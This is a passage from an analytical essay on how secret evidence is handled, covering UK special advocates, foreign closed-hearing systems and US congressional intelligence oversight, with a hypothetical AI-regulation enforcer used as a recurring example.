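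| Coercive act | What the target received | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Order to sell the Oregon wind farms | After the ruling, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it | The classified evidence |
| No Fly List before 2014 | A letter that neither confirmed nor denied the listing | The listing and all the reasons |
| No Fly List since the revision | For citizens and permanent residents, confirmation and often a summary | Classified reasons, and occasionally every reason |
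| Terrorist designation | The unclassified evidence; under the Al Haramain ruling, possibly a summary or access for a cleared lawyer | The classified evidence, which the court may read |
| TikTok law | The public evidence on which the justices relied | A classified filing that the justices did not use |

A right to see unclassified evidence helps little if officials have classified all the evidence. If the enforcer's only evidence were the informant's report, it could follow the Ralls rule and still give the data-centre company no facts to dispute. The TikTok approach would protect the company better, because the enforcer would have to justify the order with evidence the company could see. But the justices did not say what they would have done if the public evidence had been too weak.

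### Can a court hide that a case exists?

In January 2025 the British government reportedly ordered Apple to provide a way into data that customers had protected with its strongest cloud encryption. British law forbids a company to reveal such an order, known as a technical capability notice. Newspapers learned of it in February, and Apple stopped offering that encryption to new British users the same month. Apple also took its case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

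The Home Office asked the tribunal to conceal even the "bare details", namely that the case existed and that Apple and the Home Office were the parties. After a closed hearing, two judges, Rabinder Singh and Jeremy Johnson, refused in April 2025. They were not persuaded that revealing these details would damage national security, and they thought hiding the existence of a case would be an extraordinary departure from open justice. Their public judgment neither confirmed nor denied newspaper reports about what Apple had received.

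In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. British newspapers reported in October that the Home Office had since issued a second order, limited to British users' data. The tribunal had meanwhile planned a hearing on assumed facts, in which judges would decide whether an order like the one reported would be lawful, without establishing that it existed. This would let outsiders hear the legal argument while the order stayed secret. This method suits disputes about what a law permits, but it could not settle a factual question such as whether an informant had seen a training cluster or ordinary servers.

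### The case for deference

Government lawyers argue that judges should defer to officials because a judge cannot see how harmless-looking details combine into a revealing "mosaic". An AI enforcer could make the same argument. The date on which it learned of a hidden cluster might look trivial to a judge. But officials might know that only one engineer visited the site that day, so the date could reveal the source to the cluster's owner.

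Officials may also be better than judges at predicting how a foreign government will react. In the Zubaydah case, the prison in Poland was no longer much of a secret, but official confirmation could still have made other governments doubt American promises. Judging officials in hindsight can also be unfair. When the families from the B-29 case sued again, the district judge wrote that officials fifty years earlier had understood the danger of disclosure better than later readers could.

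These arguments justify some care before giving a document to the other party or the public, but they are much weaker reasons for keeping it from the judge. Fisher quotes an answer from the appeals court that sided with the widows in 1951: if a judge needs background facts to understand the danger, officials can present those in chambers too. The enforcer could tell the judge about the engineer. Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but surveillance court judges have read far more sensitive files for decades.

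The mosaic argument also has no obvious limit, since almost any fact could be part of a larger picture. The Los Angeles Times found that the government had cited national security to protect an FBI file on a schoolboy who received a lot of foreign mail because he was writing an encyclopedia. In 1971 Solicitor General Erwin Griswold warned the Supreme Court of grave danger if newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat from their publication.

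The public record of secrecy claims is biased, because when officials make a sound claim and the judge accepts it, the document stays secret and nobody outside can count the case in the government's favour. We therefore can't tell from the known failures how often deference is a mistake, but they do show that reading the file can expose errors. Anyone who opened the accident report could have noticed that it was mostly about engines and maintenance, and Alsup found the wrongly ticked boxes once he examined the evidence in Ibrahim's case.

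A judge who reads the file alone still depends on the government to explain it. Ibrahim's lawyers pressed her case for eight years, and the agent who filled in the form had to testify. If Judge Alsup had only read a list of names in chambers, he probably would not have seen anything different about Ibrahim's.

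## Can a security-cleared lawyer stand in for the excluded party?

When a judge reads a secret file alone, nobody challenges it. British courts try to solve this by appointing a special advocate, who sees the file and argues for the person who may not see it. Special advocates have exposed contradictions in the government's evidence, forced it to disclose more and sometimes won whole cases. They are much less effective when only the client knows the answer to an accusation, because they cannot talk freely to the client after reading the file.

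### Where special advocates came from

In 1990 the British government decided to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, to India as a threat to national security, and it held him in custody for six years. He could not appeal to a court and could only put his case to a panel of three advisers, without a lawyer and without knowing the full allegations. The Home Secretary did not have to follow the panel's advice, and Chahal never learned what it was.

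In *Chahal v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that the United Kingdom had not given Chahal a proper review of his detention. The judges accepted that some evidence might have to stay secret, but they pointed to Canada, where they understood that a security-cleared lawyer could question the government's witnesses in a private hearing. Parliament responded in 1997 by creating the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a tribunal for immigration cases involving national security, and giving it special advocates.

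The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended closed procedures to all civil cases in the higher courts. The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022) explains that ministers wanted this because, without closed hearings, British judges could protect secret evidence only by excluding it, so the government sometimes paid to settle claims it might have been able to defend.

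### A closed case, step by step

Abu Faraj al-Libi, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, is suing the British government. He alleges that MI5 and the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) sent the CIA questions to ask him when they knew, or should have known, that it was torturing him. His case follows the usual order, which the High Court judge, Martin Chamberlain, sets out in *Al-Libi v Home Office* (2026). Chamberlain was once a special advocate.

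In May 2024 the government asked for a declaration that would let it apply to withhold evidence. It also had to notify the Attorney General, who is the government's chief legal adviser and also appoints special advocates. Some early SIAC detainees distrusted lawyers appointed this way and refused to take part. Since a parliamentary committee criticised the system in 2005, excluded parties have almost always chosen their own advocates from a list of cleared lawyers. Al-Libi chose Tim Buley and Rachel Toney.

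An advocate can talk freely with the client and the client's ordinary lawyers until seeing the closed material. After that, the client and those lawyers can still write to the advocate, but the advocate needs permission to send them anything of substance. The Ministry of Justice's *Closed Material Procedure* (2024) describes an informal arrangement under which government lawyers can approve a message without involving the court. This saves time, but the advocate has to show the message to the other side.

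The advocate then reads the file, which may contain analysts' conclusions without the reports behind them. In one case, judges ruled that special advocates at SIAC should receive the material an assessment's author had used to justify it, according to Counsel's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Special Immigration Appeals Commission*. An advocate who saw only the conclusion might not discover that it depended on one unreliable informant.

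Next, the advocate argues that the client should see more, either the documents themselves or a gist. The High Court's *R (Witness IIA126) v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* (2026) credits special advocates' "diligence and careful work" for an agreement to release gists of some closed material. But the 2013 Act bars judges from ordering disclosure they consider damaging to national security, as Solicitor News' *High Court rejects further Green Hearings disclosure* reports. Even if the judge decides that disclosure would be safe, the government can refuse, though the judge may then stop it from relying on the document or make it concede the point.

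Officials can also disagree about whether a gist is safe to publish. When a coroner in Northern Ireland wanted to publish one about the killing of Liam Paul Thompson, the chief constable supported publication, but the Northern Ireland Secretary fought it as far as the Supreme Court (Deb, Murray and Tan, 2025, *Legacy Issues*).

The client and their ordinary lawyers must leave the courtroom during the closed hearing. Middle East Eye's *UK government lawyers use 'secret evidence' to justify ban on Palestine Action* reports that Huda Ammori, a co-founder of the banned protest group, had to leave along with the press and public. Her special advocate stayed but could not tell her what the government said. Special advocates can also question witnesses. In the High Court's *MOD Judgment No 3* (2025), Chamberlain recalls telling special advocates to put written questions to a Ministry of Defence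 witness because the ministry's evidence needed further investigation.

Finally, the judge writes an open judgment and, where necessary, a closed one that the client cannot read, so the client may lose without learning the decisive reason.

### Why the lawyer may miss an alibi

Suppose an informant says that a man met a bomb-maker in a Birmingham café on the afternoon of 4 March. The man was at his daughter's school in Leeds, and her teacher could confirm it. His special advocate can ask whether the informant was paid, how well he knew the man's face, and whether phone records support the story. But she cannot ask the man where he was on 4 March, because the question would reveal the allegation, so she never hears about the teacher.

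Or perhaps the man did go to the café, but to buy a used car from someone whose other activities he knew nothing about. The advocate might confirm every detail of the informant's report and still not know that the meeting was innocent. She could have asked the man about his movements before she opened the file, but she didn't yet know which day or city mattered.

Chamberlain gave a similar example in 2012, while he was a special advocate. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Special Advocate* (2023) quotes him as saying that he would "never know if [the man] had an alibi", nor would the court. The senior judge Lord Bingham compared the job to "taking blind shots at a hidden target". The advocate has a better chance when the weakness is in the file itself, for example when two reports place the man in different cities at the same time.

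### How much must the client learn?

In *A v. United Kingdom* (February 2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on Britain's detention without trial of foreign terrorism suspects after the September 2001 attacks. It held that a special advocate cannot do the job properly unless the client knows enough about the allegations to give useful instructions. The government could keep its evidence secret if it gave the detainee a specific allegation, such as attending a named training camp between certain dates, but not if it relied mainly on that evidence and told him only that he was involved in terrorism.

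In *AF (No 3)*, decided in June 2009, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this rule to control orders. These orders could confine terrorism suspects to their homes for much of the day and restrict whom they met. The judges held that a suspect must receive this minimum even if the secret evidence seems overwhelming. In the café example, "You met a bomb-maker in Birmingham on 4 March" would probably be enough, but "You have associated with extremists" would not.

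The rule can force the government to choose between disclosing a secret and lifting a restriction. In AF's case, it revoked the control order rather than tell him more. Lord Hoffmann followed the European ruling reluctantly because he thought it was wrong and might destroy the control order system. His worry was reasonable, since a single detail can sometimes identify an informant. But without the rule, the government could restrict someone for years because of a mistake they could easily have corrected if they had been told about it.

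The rule does not cover every closed case. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to apply it automatically to an immigration officer who said he had lost his security clearance because of discrimination. The judges thought he had less at stake than someone under a control order. English courts have also declined to apply the rule to appeals against deportation, because the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights does not cover immigration decisions. But companies can sometimes benefit from it. In 2015 the Court of Appeal applied it to an Iranian bank that the Treasury had shut out of Britain's financial markets.

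### When special advocates changed the result

In 2004 SIAC allowed the appeal of M, a Libyan whom the government had detained as a suspected terrorist. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision, and Lord Woolf, the Lord Chief Justice, said the case showed that special advocates could help detainees obtain justice. Two years later, the Home Office gave SIAC conflicting accounts of the same false passport in two separate cases. The contradiction came to light because one special advocate happened to be working on both.

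Special advocates have won for people who did not know what their case was about. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence leaked a list of Afghans who wanted to move to Britain, and it then obtained a court order that stopped anyone from revealing the leak. From late 2023 it disclosed the leak in closed hearings in existing Afghan cases (11KBW, 2026). A secret relocation scheme had excluded two people on the list, a judge and a journalist. Their special advocates challenged the exclusion and won in April 2024. The court published the ruling only in August 2025, after the leak had become public (Administrative Court Blog, *Divisional Court publishes CLOSED judgment in successful challenge*, 2025). The published text of the High Court's *R (CX1) v Secretary of State for Defence* contains redactions and gists that the special advocates agreed with government lawyers.

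The advocates could probably win without instructions because the court was deciding whether officials had acted lawfully, and the ministry's own papers contained much of what they needed. But the arrangement removed a client's usual control over a case. Doughty Street Chambers' *Secret Court of Appeal judgment addressing the Afghan data leak* (2025) describes later appeals that neither the Afghans nor their ordinary lawyers knew about, so the clients could not object to an argument, offer new facts or decide to settle.

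### The review and the refusal to take new work

Parliament required a review of the 2013 Act as soon as practicable after June 2018, but the government did not appoint the reviewer, the retired High Court judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, until February 2021. It published his report in November 2022, 11 months after he finished it. Ouseley concluded that the Act was broadly achieving its aims and that most of the fears raised in Parliament about how it would operate had not come true. His remit did not allow him to consider whether closed hearings should exist, so his findings are little help in judging whether they are fair in principle.

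Ouseley also found that judges had never revoked a declaration allowing a closed procedure, although the Act requires them to review each one. This could mean that the original decisions were sound, or that judges rarely reconsider them. He agreed with both sides that closed procedures make cases much slower. The special advocates blamed the government, which blamed their requests for disclosure, and Ouseley said he could not settle who was right. He found serious shortages of support staff and training, especially in Northern Ireland, and made 20 recommendations.

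Thirty-three special advocates had sent Ouseley a joint submission in June 2021. Angus McCullough, one of them, writes in UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) that together they had worked on every case under the Act. They accused the government of breaking promises it had made to get the Act through Parliament, including better support and a database of closed judgments. Government lawyers could remember earlier secret rulings from their own cases, but a special advocate might have no way to find them. Ouseley also called for both improvements, though he didn't stand to benefit from them as the advocates did.

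For *Special Advocates in the Adversarial System* (2019), the legal scholar John Jackson interviewed special advocates as well as the judges and lawyers who work with them. He compared several countries' systems and argued for changes that would let special advocates challenge the government more effectively. Interviews like his can show how special advocates work, but not how often closed hearings reach the wrong result, because the interviewees lack the excluded person's account.

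In April 2024, 25 special advocates, including 16 King's Counsel (senior barristers), told the Attorney General that they would accept no new appointments until the government provided proper support. They were a majority of the special advocates in England, Wales and Northern Ireland (Rozenberg, *Secret courts in crisis*, 2024). The next month, in its response to Ouseley's report, the government agreed to propose rules that would let special advocates file their own closed arguments and would recognise their confidential channel for messages from clients. It rejected four recommendations, including one to let special advocates attend settlement talks, arguing that such talks concern only the open evidence and usually take place in insecure rooms. But without a special advocate there, the client has to judge an offer with no one on his side who knows how strong the secret evidence is.

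On 1 July 2024 almost every special advocate on the official list signed another letter of complaint. Those who had refused new work were still refusing it, according to the letter, quoted in McCullough (2024). It is unclear how many have since returned, but courts still use closed material procedures. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) records 13 applications and 16 declarations in the year to June 2025. Some of the declarations came from older applications. Judges gave five closed and six open final judgments on the substance of cases that year.

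The report's case list also shows how slow the procedure can be. Police in Northern Ireland applied for a closed procedure in January 2016 in wrongful arrest claims by Simone Higgins and Anthony Lee, and the judge dismissed the claims in 2025. The chipmaker Nexperia's challenge to a government order under the National Security and Investment Act was still going more than two years after the government applied for a closed procedure. If an AI enforcer halted a company's training run, the company might win its case only after the run had lost its value.

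### The search of Rachel Toney's safe

Toney had represented Abu Zubaydah in a similar claim against Britain, which settled in July 2025. The US Supreme Court had ended his request for CIA evidence in 2022. Toney twice asked the government to collect her closed files from the settled claim, but they stayed in the safe at her chambers. She then used them to argue that the government should search more widely for evidence about al-Libi. In December Chamberlain ruled in her favour on the scope of the search.

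SIS had already asked for the files, but its requests became more urgent after Toney used them. She asked to keep them until a hearing in February and suggested she might take the question to the judge. An SIS lawyer replied that the service's trust in her "has been dented". Lawyers at SIS and MI5 discussed reporting her to the official responsible for her security clearance, her professional regulator and the Attorney General.

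On the afternoon of 20 January 2026, three government employees went to Toney's chambers while she was out. One came from the team defending the government against al-Libi. Chambers staff gave them access to the safe, and they took the Zubaydah files, including her notes, and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. They also removed files she held for the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, but put those back when they realised what they were. Toney had emailed less than an hour earlier to refuse permission to take her notes, but the officer in charge had already left his office and did not see the message.

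The government returned the files in February under an order it agreed to. Its most senior lawyer apologised for what she called "a collective failure". Chamberlain found that the search was lawful, that SIS had not acted for an improper purpose, and that no lawyer for the government had read Toney's papers. But he called it "glaringly inappropriate" that someone from the opposing legal team had looked through her safe. His past as a special advocate may have made him sympathetic to her, but many of his criticisms rest on the government's own emails.

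The government set up the Special Advocates' Support Office in 2006 to give special advocates independent help, although its staff work for the same department as the government's trial lawyers. In *Tariq*, the Supreme Court had expressed confidence in the separation between the two groups. A member of the support office took part in the search, and Chamberlain thought the office should have resisted it. The government promised new rules for collecting files, and he put off deciding whether the court should do more until he had seen them.

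Chamberlain also ruled that special advocates need permission from the government or the court to use closed documents from one case in another. He had read about security reasons for this that he could not publish. The rule prevents advocates from reusing secret files at will, but it could also make a contradiction like the one about the false passport harder to expose. Chamberlain said an advocate who notices such a contradiction should ask the court, as Toney had proposed to do.

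### Canada, Guantánamo and the Data Protection Review Court

Other systems give the lawyer more contact with the client than Britain does, or less.

| System | Who chooses the lawyer | Contact after the lawyer sees the file | What the client learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| British special advocates | Usually the client, from a cleared list | Messages to the client need approval | A gist, if the 2009 rule applies |
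| Canadian special advocates | A judge, normally following the client's preference | With the judge's permission | A summary of the case |
| Guantánamo detention cases | The client, from lawyers who can get clearance | Continues, but the lawyer cannot reveal secrets | The unclassified evidence |
| Data Protection Review Court | The court | Only written questions that officials have cleared | A standard reply |

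In 2007 Canada's Supreme Court struck down a procedure for deporting foreigners as security threats, because only the judge and the government saw the secret evidence. Parliament added special advocates the next year, borrowing back a Canadian idea that had influenced the Chahal judgment. In 2009 ministers withdrew evidence against Adil Charkaoui, a Moroccan living in Montreal, rather than disclose as much as a judge ordered. Their case collapsed because they accepted that the remaining evidence was not enough. In *Harkat* (2014), the Supreme Court upheld the new system, but said judges should be generous in allowing special advocates to speak to their clients. To stop a conversation, the government must show a risk that is real, not speculative.

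At Guantánamo, the detainee's own lawyer can get a security clearance, read much of the secret file and keep meeting the client. The lawyer in the café example could not say "An informant saw you in Birmingham", but could ask the man to describe his whole month and recognise the importance of Leeds when he mentioned it. In 2009 Judge Richard Leon ordered the release of Mohammed el Gharani, whom the government accused of belonging to a London-based al-Qaeda cell. Leon questioned how a boy from a poor family in Saudi Arabia could have joined it. A client can often supply personal history like this without seeing any intelligence.

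Continued contact with the client gives the lawyer more chances to reveal a secret by accident, so the government controls the meetings closely. In 2013, defence lawyers in the Guantánamo military trials learned that a device that looked like a smoke detector in a meeting room contained a microphone. Officials denied listening to confidential conversations, but clients had reason to be careful about what they said.

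The United States also has cleared lawyers in a special deportation court that Congress created in 1996. The Justice Department filed the court's first application on 15 July 2026. CBS News' *DOJ tests limits of secretive, never-before-used court to deport suspected terrorist* explains that accused people cannot see the classified evidence, but permanent residents can have a cleared lawyer. Vladeck's *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court* notes that independent federal judges run the court, whereas ordinary immigration judges work for the Justice Department.

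The Data Protection Review Court gives the person it is meant to help the least information. In 2020 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, struck down an agreement on sending Europeans' personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans could not effectively challenge American surveillance. President Biden created the review court by executive order in 2022. A European first complains through a national data protection authority to a civil liberties official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The complainant can then ask three of the review court's judges to review the official's decision. A special advocate sees the classified file and argues for the complainant's interests, but is not the complainant's lawyer.

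The complainant eventually receives a letter saying that the judges either found no violation or ordered a remedy, without saying which. The letter doesn't confirm or deny surveillance, so someone the NSA never watched would get the same letter as someone whose messages it had collected illegally and then had to delete. This stops foreign spies from using complaints to find out whether they are under surveillance, and the judges can still order agencies to correct violations. But complainants cannot tell whether the procedure helped them, or identify a factual mistake to raise in another complaint.

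Despite its name, the review court is part of the executive branch. The Attorney General appoints its judges but can remove them only for reasons such as misconduct. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the current data agreement, arguing that the review court was not independent enough. The General Court ruled against him on 3 September 2025, relying on the judges' protection from dismissal and on rules that bar the Attorney General and the intelligence agencies from interfering with their work.

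The General Court considered American law only as it stood in July 2023, when the European Commission approved the agreement. It therefore did not assess the effect of President Trump's decision in January 2025 to remove three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews how the complaints system works. Latombe appealed in October 2025 to the Court of Justice, which had already struck down two earlier data agreements with the United States.

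## Do legislators with access to secrets restrain the agencies they oversee?

A special advocate works on one case at a time, but a member of an intelligence committee can ask about almost anything an agency does. A majority of the committee can propose to cut the agency's budget or change its powers. The Senate's committee has published a damning account of CIA torture, and two of its members may have helped to close a surveillance programme that the public had never heard of. But a member who objects to a secret policy and loses the vote can tell almost nobody outside the committee.

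### How Congress got its committees

For its first 25 years, the CIA answered to a few senior members of the armed services committees, who mostly trusted it to regulate itself. In 1974 the press reported that it had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. This spying and the CIA's activities around elections in Chile led each house of Congress to open an investigation in 1975, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. Senator Frank Church's committee documented plots to assassinate foreign leaders and the FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King. The Senate set up a lasting intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977.

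Since 1980 the law has required the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", including about illegal activities and significant failures. The president must approve each covert action and report it to the committees. They also write the annual act that authorises intelligence spending, and can subpoena documents and witnesses.

The Senate committee can also vote by majority to publish secrets. The president then has five days to object in writing. If he does, the committee can ask the full Senate to overrule him after a debate in closed session. The Senate has never published anything over a president's objection this way. The House committee first used a similar rule in 2018, when its Republican majority released a memo accusing the FBI of misleading the surveillance court about Carter Page. The memo suited President Trump, who approved its release.

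### Briefings for eight people

MS NOW's *Secret memo, public strikes* notes that in "extraordinary circumstances" a president can limit notice of a covert action to eight senior members of Congress. They are each party's leader in each house and its senior member on each intelligence committee.

Presidents sometimes have good reasons to limit how many legislators they inform. In January 1980 the CIA smuggled six American diplomats out of Tehran with the help of Canada, which had sheltered them and had insisted that the Carter administration not inform Congress beforehand.

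A legislator who cannot discuss a secret with staff or experts may not understand it. In July 2003 officials briefed Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, about the NSA's warrantless surveillance. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand, because he could not show the letter to his staff. Rockefeller said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and, without advice, felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme. He kept a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's secure rooms, but the administration could still say that it had informed both parties.

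Members usually cannot take notes away from these briefings, so it can be hard to establish later what officials told them. In 2009 the CIA listed four dates on which it said it had briefed Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, about its interrogations. Graham kept daily logs, which showed no briefing on three of those dates, and the CIA accepted that he was right.

Other committee members get more help from staff, but they cannot describe classified information to voters, or to most colleagues without the committee's permission. The Constitution does protect members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing. Lauren Harper, of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, urged Senator Mark Kelly to do the same with a secret legal opinion he had read in 2025. Kelly's colleagues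 could still have punished him or removed him from his committees, and the agencies might have told him less afterwards, which could have kept him from discovering later abuses.

### Why members may not try very hard

Secrecy also affects how much effort legislators put into oversight. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that voters rarely reward intelligence oversight. A senator on the agriculture committee hears from farmers and can tell them what she has won. Few interest groups follow intelligence closely, and a senator who stops a bad spying programme cannot mention it in a campaign. Zegart found that the intelligence committees held fewer hearings and produced less legislation than committees on subjects such as banking. Hearing counts are a crude measure of restraint, especially when much of the work happens in private, but they fit her account of the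 incentives.

Few members join the congressional intelligence committees knowing much about intelligence, and Zegart argues that limits on how long they may serve there made it harder to learn. The Senate abolished its eight-year limit in 2004, while the House kept one for most members. A legislator overseeing an AI enforcer would have to learn about chips and model training as well as intelligence.

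The third problem Zegart identifies is that the intelligence committees authorise spending but the appropriations committees provide the money, so an agency that dislikes the intelligence committees' conditions can seek better terms from the appropriations committees. Halchin and Kaiser (2012), in an earlier *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, add that each intelligence committee has exclusive legislative authority over only the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence. The 9/11 Commission called the system "dysfunctional" and proposed either creating a joint committee of both houses or giving each intelligence committee the power to both authorise and appropriate funds. Congress did neither, because either change would have taken power from other members.

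### Patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz gave a more favourable explanation of why legislators inspect so little. They compared routine inspection, in which legislators examine samples of an agency's work for violations, to a police patrol. Legislators can also rely on fire alarms. They give citizens, companies and interest groups the means to notice a problem and complain, and then act when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress sensibly preferred alarms, which take less effort and draw attention to violations that voters care about.

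Few people can raise an alarm about a secret agency. People cannot complain about an action they have not noticed, and the employees who know about it may face prison for speaking. Legislators then have to rely on patrols, in which they look for problems themselves. Zegart thinks they get the least reward for this kind of oversight.

Some ways of alerting legislators to problems still work. Press reports prompted the investigations of the 1970s. After the Iran-Contra scandal, Congress gave the CIA an independent inspector general in 1989, who must report serious problems to the committees.

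### What Ron Wyden could say before 2013

Senator Ron Wyden learned about the NSA's phone records programme through his committee's routine oversight. He and Mark Udall, a Colorado Democrat on the same committee, had read the secret interpretation of Section 215 that allowed it. On 26 May 2011, as the Senate prepared to renew the section, Wyden warned that when Americans discovered how the government had interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". He could not say what the interpretation was. He and Udall had proposed an amendment against secret interpretations of surveillance law, but withdrew it in return for a promise of committee hearings. The Senate renewed the section by 72 votes to 23.

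Outsiders learned from Wyden's warning that there was a secret interpretation to ask for. *The New York Times* and the ACLU sued for documents about it that October. A federal judge ruled against the newspaper in May 2012, and the government kept the interpretation secret.

Senator Ron Wyden tried to make an official disclose the NSA's secret bulk collection of Americans' phone records. At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "Not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false, but saying so would have revealed the programme. His staff had sent the question to Clapper's office the day before, and after the hearing they asked the office to correct the answer, but it did not. After Edward Snowden's first leak was published that June, Clapper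 apologised for a "clearly erroneous" answer and said he had misunderstood the question.

Wyden was hindered by his colleagues as well as by secrecy. Most of his committee also knew about the bulk collection programme but supported it, and the ban on discussing it prevented the minority from appealing to anyone outside the committee. In October 2013 the committee voted 11 to 4 for a bill that would have kept the programme going. Congress ended bulk collection only after two years of public debate.

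Wyden and Udall may have had more effect on another programme, which collected records of Americans' emails in bulk. They said they spent much of 2011 asking for evidence that it was useful, and that the NSA closed it that year after officials failed to produce any. Officials said they closed it for operational reasons, so the senators may be claiming too much credit. Voters could not have credited the senators at the time, because the public did not learn of the programme until 2013.

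### The Senate's inquiry into CIA detention

In 2002 the CIA told only the leaders of the intelligence committees about its harsh interrogations of terrorism suspects. It did not brief the full Senate committee until 6 September 2006, a few hours before President Bush announced the programme. After *The New York Times* reported in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations, the committee sent staff to read the written records of what the tapes had shown. The records described much harsher treatment than the CIA had told members about. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the whole programme.

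The CIA refused to send its files to the Senate. Committee staff had to work in a building the agency had rented in Virginia, on computers it supplied. The agency promised to stay out of the staff's part of the network. Contractors checked more than six million pages before the staff could read them. In 2010, CIA employees twice removed documents the agency had already provided, more than 900 in all.

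Republicans on the committee withdrew from the inquiry in 2009, after the Justice Department widened a criminal investigation into the interrogations. The staff did not interview the CIA officers involved, who might have been at legal risk, and instead relied on cables, emails and transcripts of earlier interviews. Critics later argued that this made the report unfair. But the records let the staff compare what the CIA had told Congress and the White House with what its officers were telling one another.

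The files included an internal CIA review that, according to the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, supported many of the staff's findings. The agency disputed those findings in its official reply of June 2013. The staff took a printed copy of part of the review to a Senate safe without the CIA's permission, fearing that it would disappear as other documents had. The CIA suspected the staff of obtaining the review improperly, and in January 2014 told Feinstein that it had searched the committee's side of the network. The CIA's acting general counsel referred the staff to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. He had been a lawyer for the unit that ran the detention programme, and the committee's report named him more than 1,600 times.

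In a Senate speech that March, Feinstein said the CIA may have violated the Constitution. Its director, John Brennan, denied that the agency had hacked the Senate's computers. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and that the accusation against the staff rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody, and a review board that Brennan appointed blamed unclear rules about the shared network and recommended no punishments.

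The committee had approved its report in December 2012 by nine votes to six. In April 2014 it voted 11 to 3 to seek publication of the summary and conclusions. After months of argument over redactions, it published a summary of about 500 pages on 9 December, from a report of more than 6,700. The committee counted 119 detainees, at least 26 of whom the CIA had held wrongly by the agency's own standards. It also examined 20 of the successes that the CIA had most often credited to harsh interrogation, and found the claims wrong in fundamental respects. The CIA admitted serious failings in running the programme but maintained that detainees interrogated this way had provided valuable intelligence.

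This was a considerable success for cleared oversight. The committee obtained files that no detainee's lawyer or foreign court had been able to get, and it published enough of them for others to dispute its conclusions. In 2015 the Senate voted 78 to 21 to restrict all American interrogators to methods in the Army's published manual, and the rule became law.

The inquiry came too late to stop the torture, because President Obama had ended the programme in January 2009. The full report is still secret. When Republicans took control of the Senate in 2015, the committee's new chairman, Richard Burr, asked agencies to return their copies, and an appeals court ruled the next year that the report was a congressional document not covered by the Freedom of Information Act. A legislature examining the enforcer's raw intelligence might have to work in the enforcer's building, so it would need control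 over its own computers there before it began.

### The legal opinion on boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 the US military began attacking boats that it said were carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. Three days later the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel completed a classified opinion on why such attacks were lawful. Congress learned of the opinion from the press. Attorney General Pam Bondi then refused to discuss it at an oversight hearing, according to Senator Mazie Hirono's office, although a nominee for Army general counsel confirmed at another hearing that it existed.

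Officials first described the reasoning to selected members. Two congressional sources told CNN that T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the office, told the members that the strikes did not count as "hostilities" under the law that limits how long a president can fight without Congress's approval. Newsday reported that after Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth briefed another group, Republicans either expressed confidence in the campaign or said nothing, while Democrats asked for more information.

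In mid-November the administration let members of Congress and their staff read the opinion. The Intercept (2025) reported that only 20 copies were available, in a secure room, which caused delays. By then the Senate had rejected two resolutions to restrict military action in the region. In a letter published by his office, Senator Richard Blumenthal and his colleagues asked for the opinion's release, with redactions to protect military personnel and intelligence. The version from Senator Tim Kaine's office, *Kaine, Colleagues Demand Trump Administration Declassify & Release DOJ Legal Memo*, lists 13 signatories, who pointed out that the Justice Department had published its opinions on strikes in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018.

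Kaine could compare the government's law with its conduct because he had read the opinion, the military's targeting order and the classified reports on individual attacks. In a public letter to Trump on 3 August 2026, Kaine (2026) wrote that the opinion approved strikes only under specific factual conditions. He concluded that the military had killed people "far beyond" those whom the opinion allowed it to target, including some who were not involved in drug trafficking. He could not reveal the conditions or the list of targeted groups, so readers cannot check his conclusion. A White House official had told MS NOW that intelligence agencies linked every boat to a designated terrorist group and to drug trafficking at the time.

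Kaine's letter did not clearly stop the attacks. In *Kaine Statement on Latest Reporting on U.S. Strikes Targeting Random Fishing Boats*, his office says that one day after the letter, the Pentagon announced the end of the operation. But CNN's *US launches deadly strike on alleged drug boat* reports that the military had already paused its strikes after 21 June, for unknown reasons, and that it killed two more people on 23 August. By then the campaign had killed more than 220 people.

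Congress also used the budget to press for disclosure. Reader Supported News' *Hegseth Refuses to Show Congress Video of Strike on Shipwrecked Survivors* reports that in December 2025 members put a clause in the annual defence bill that would freeze part of Hegseth's travel budget until he gave Congress unedited videos of the strikes and the orders behind them. That month, lawmakers received classified briefings on a second attack on 2 September, which killed two survivors of the first. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called what he saw "one of the most troubling things" of his career. Castanet's *Lawmakers hear from Navy admiral who ordered attack* says most of the other lawmakers declined to comment.

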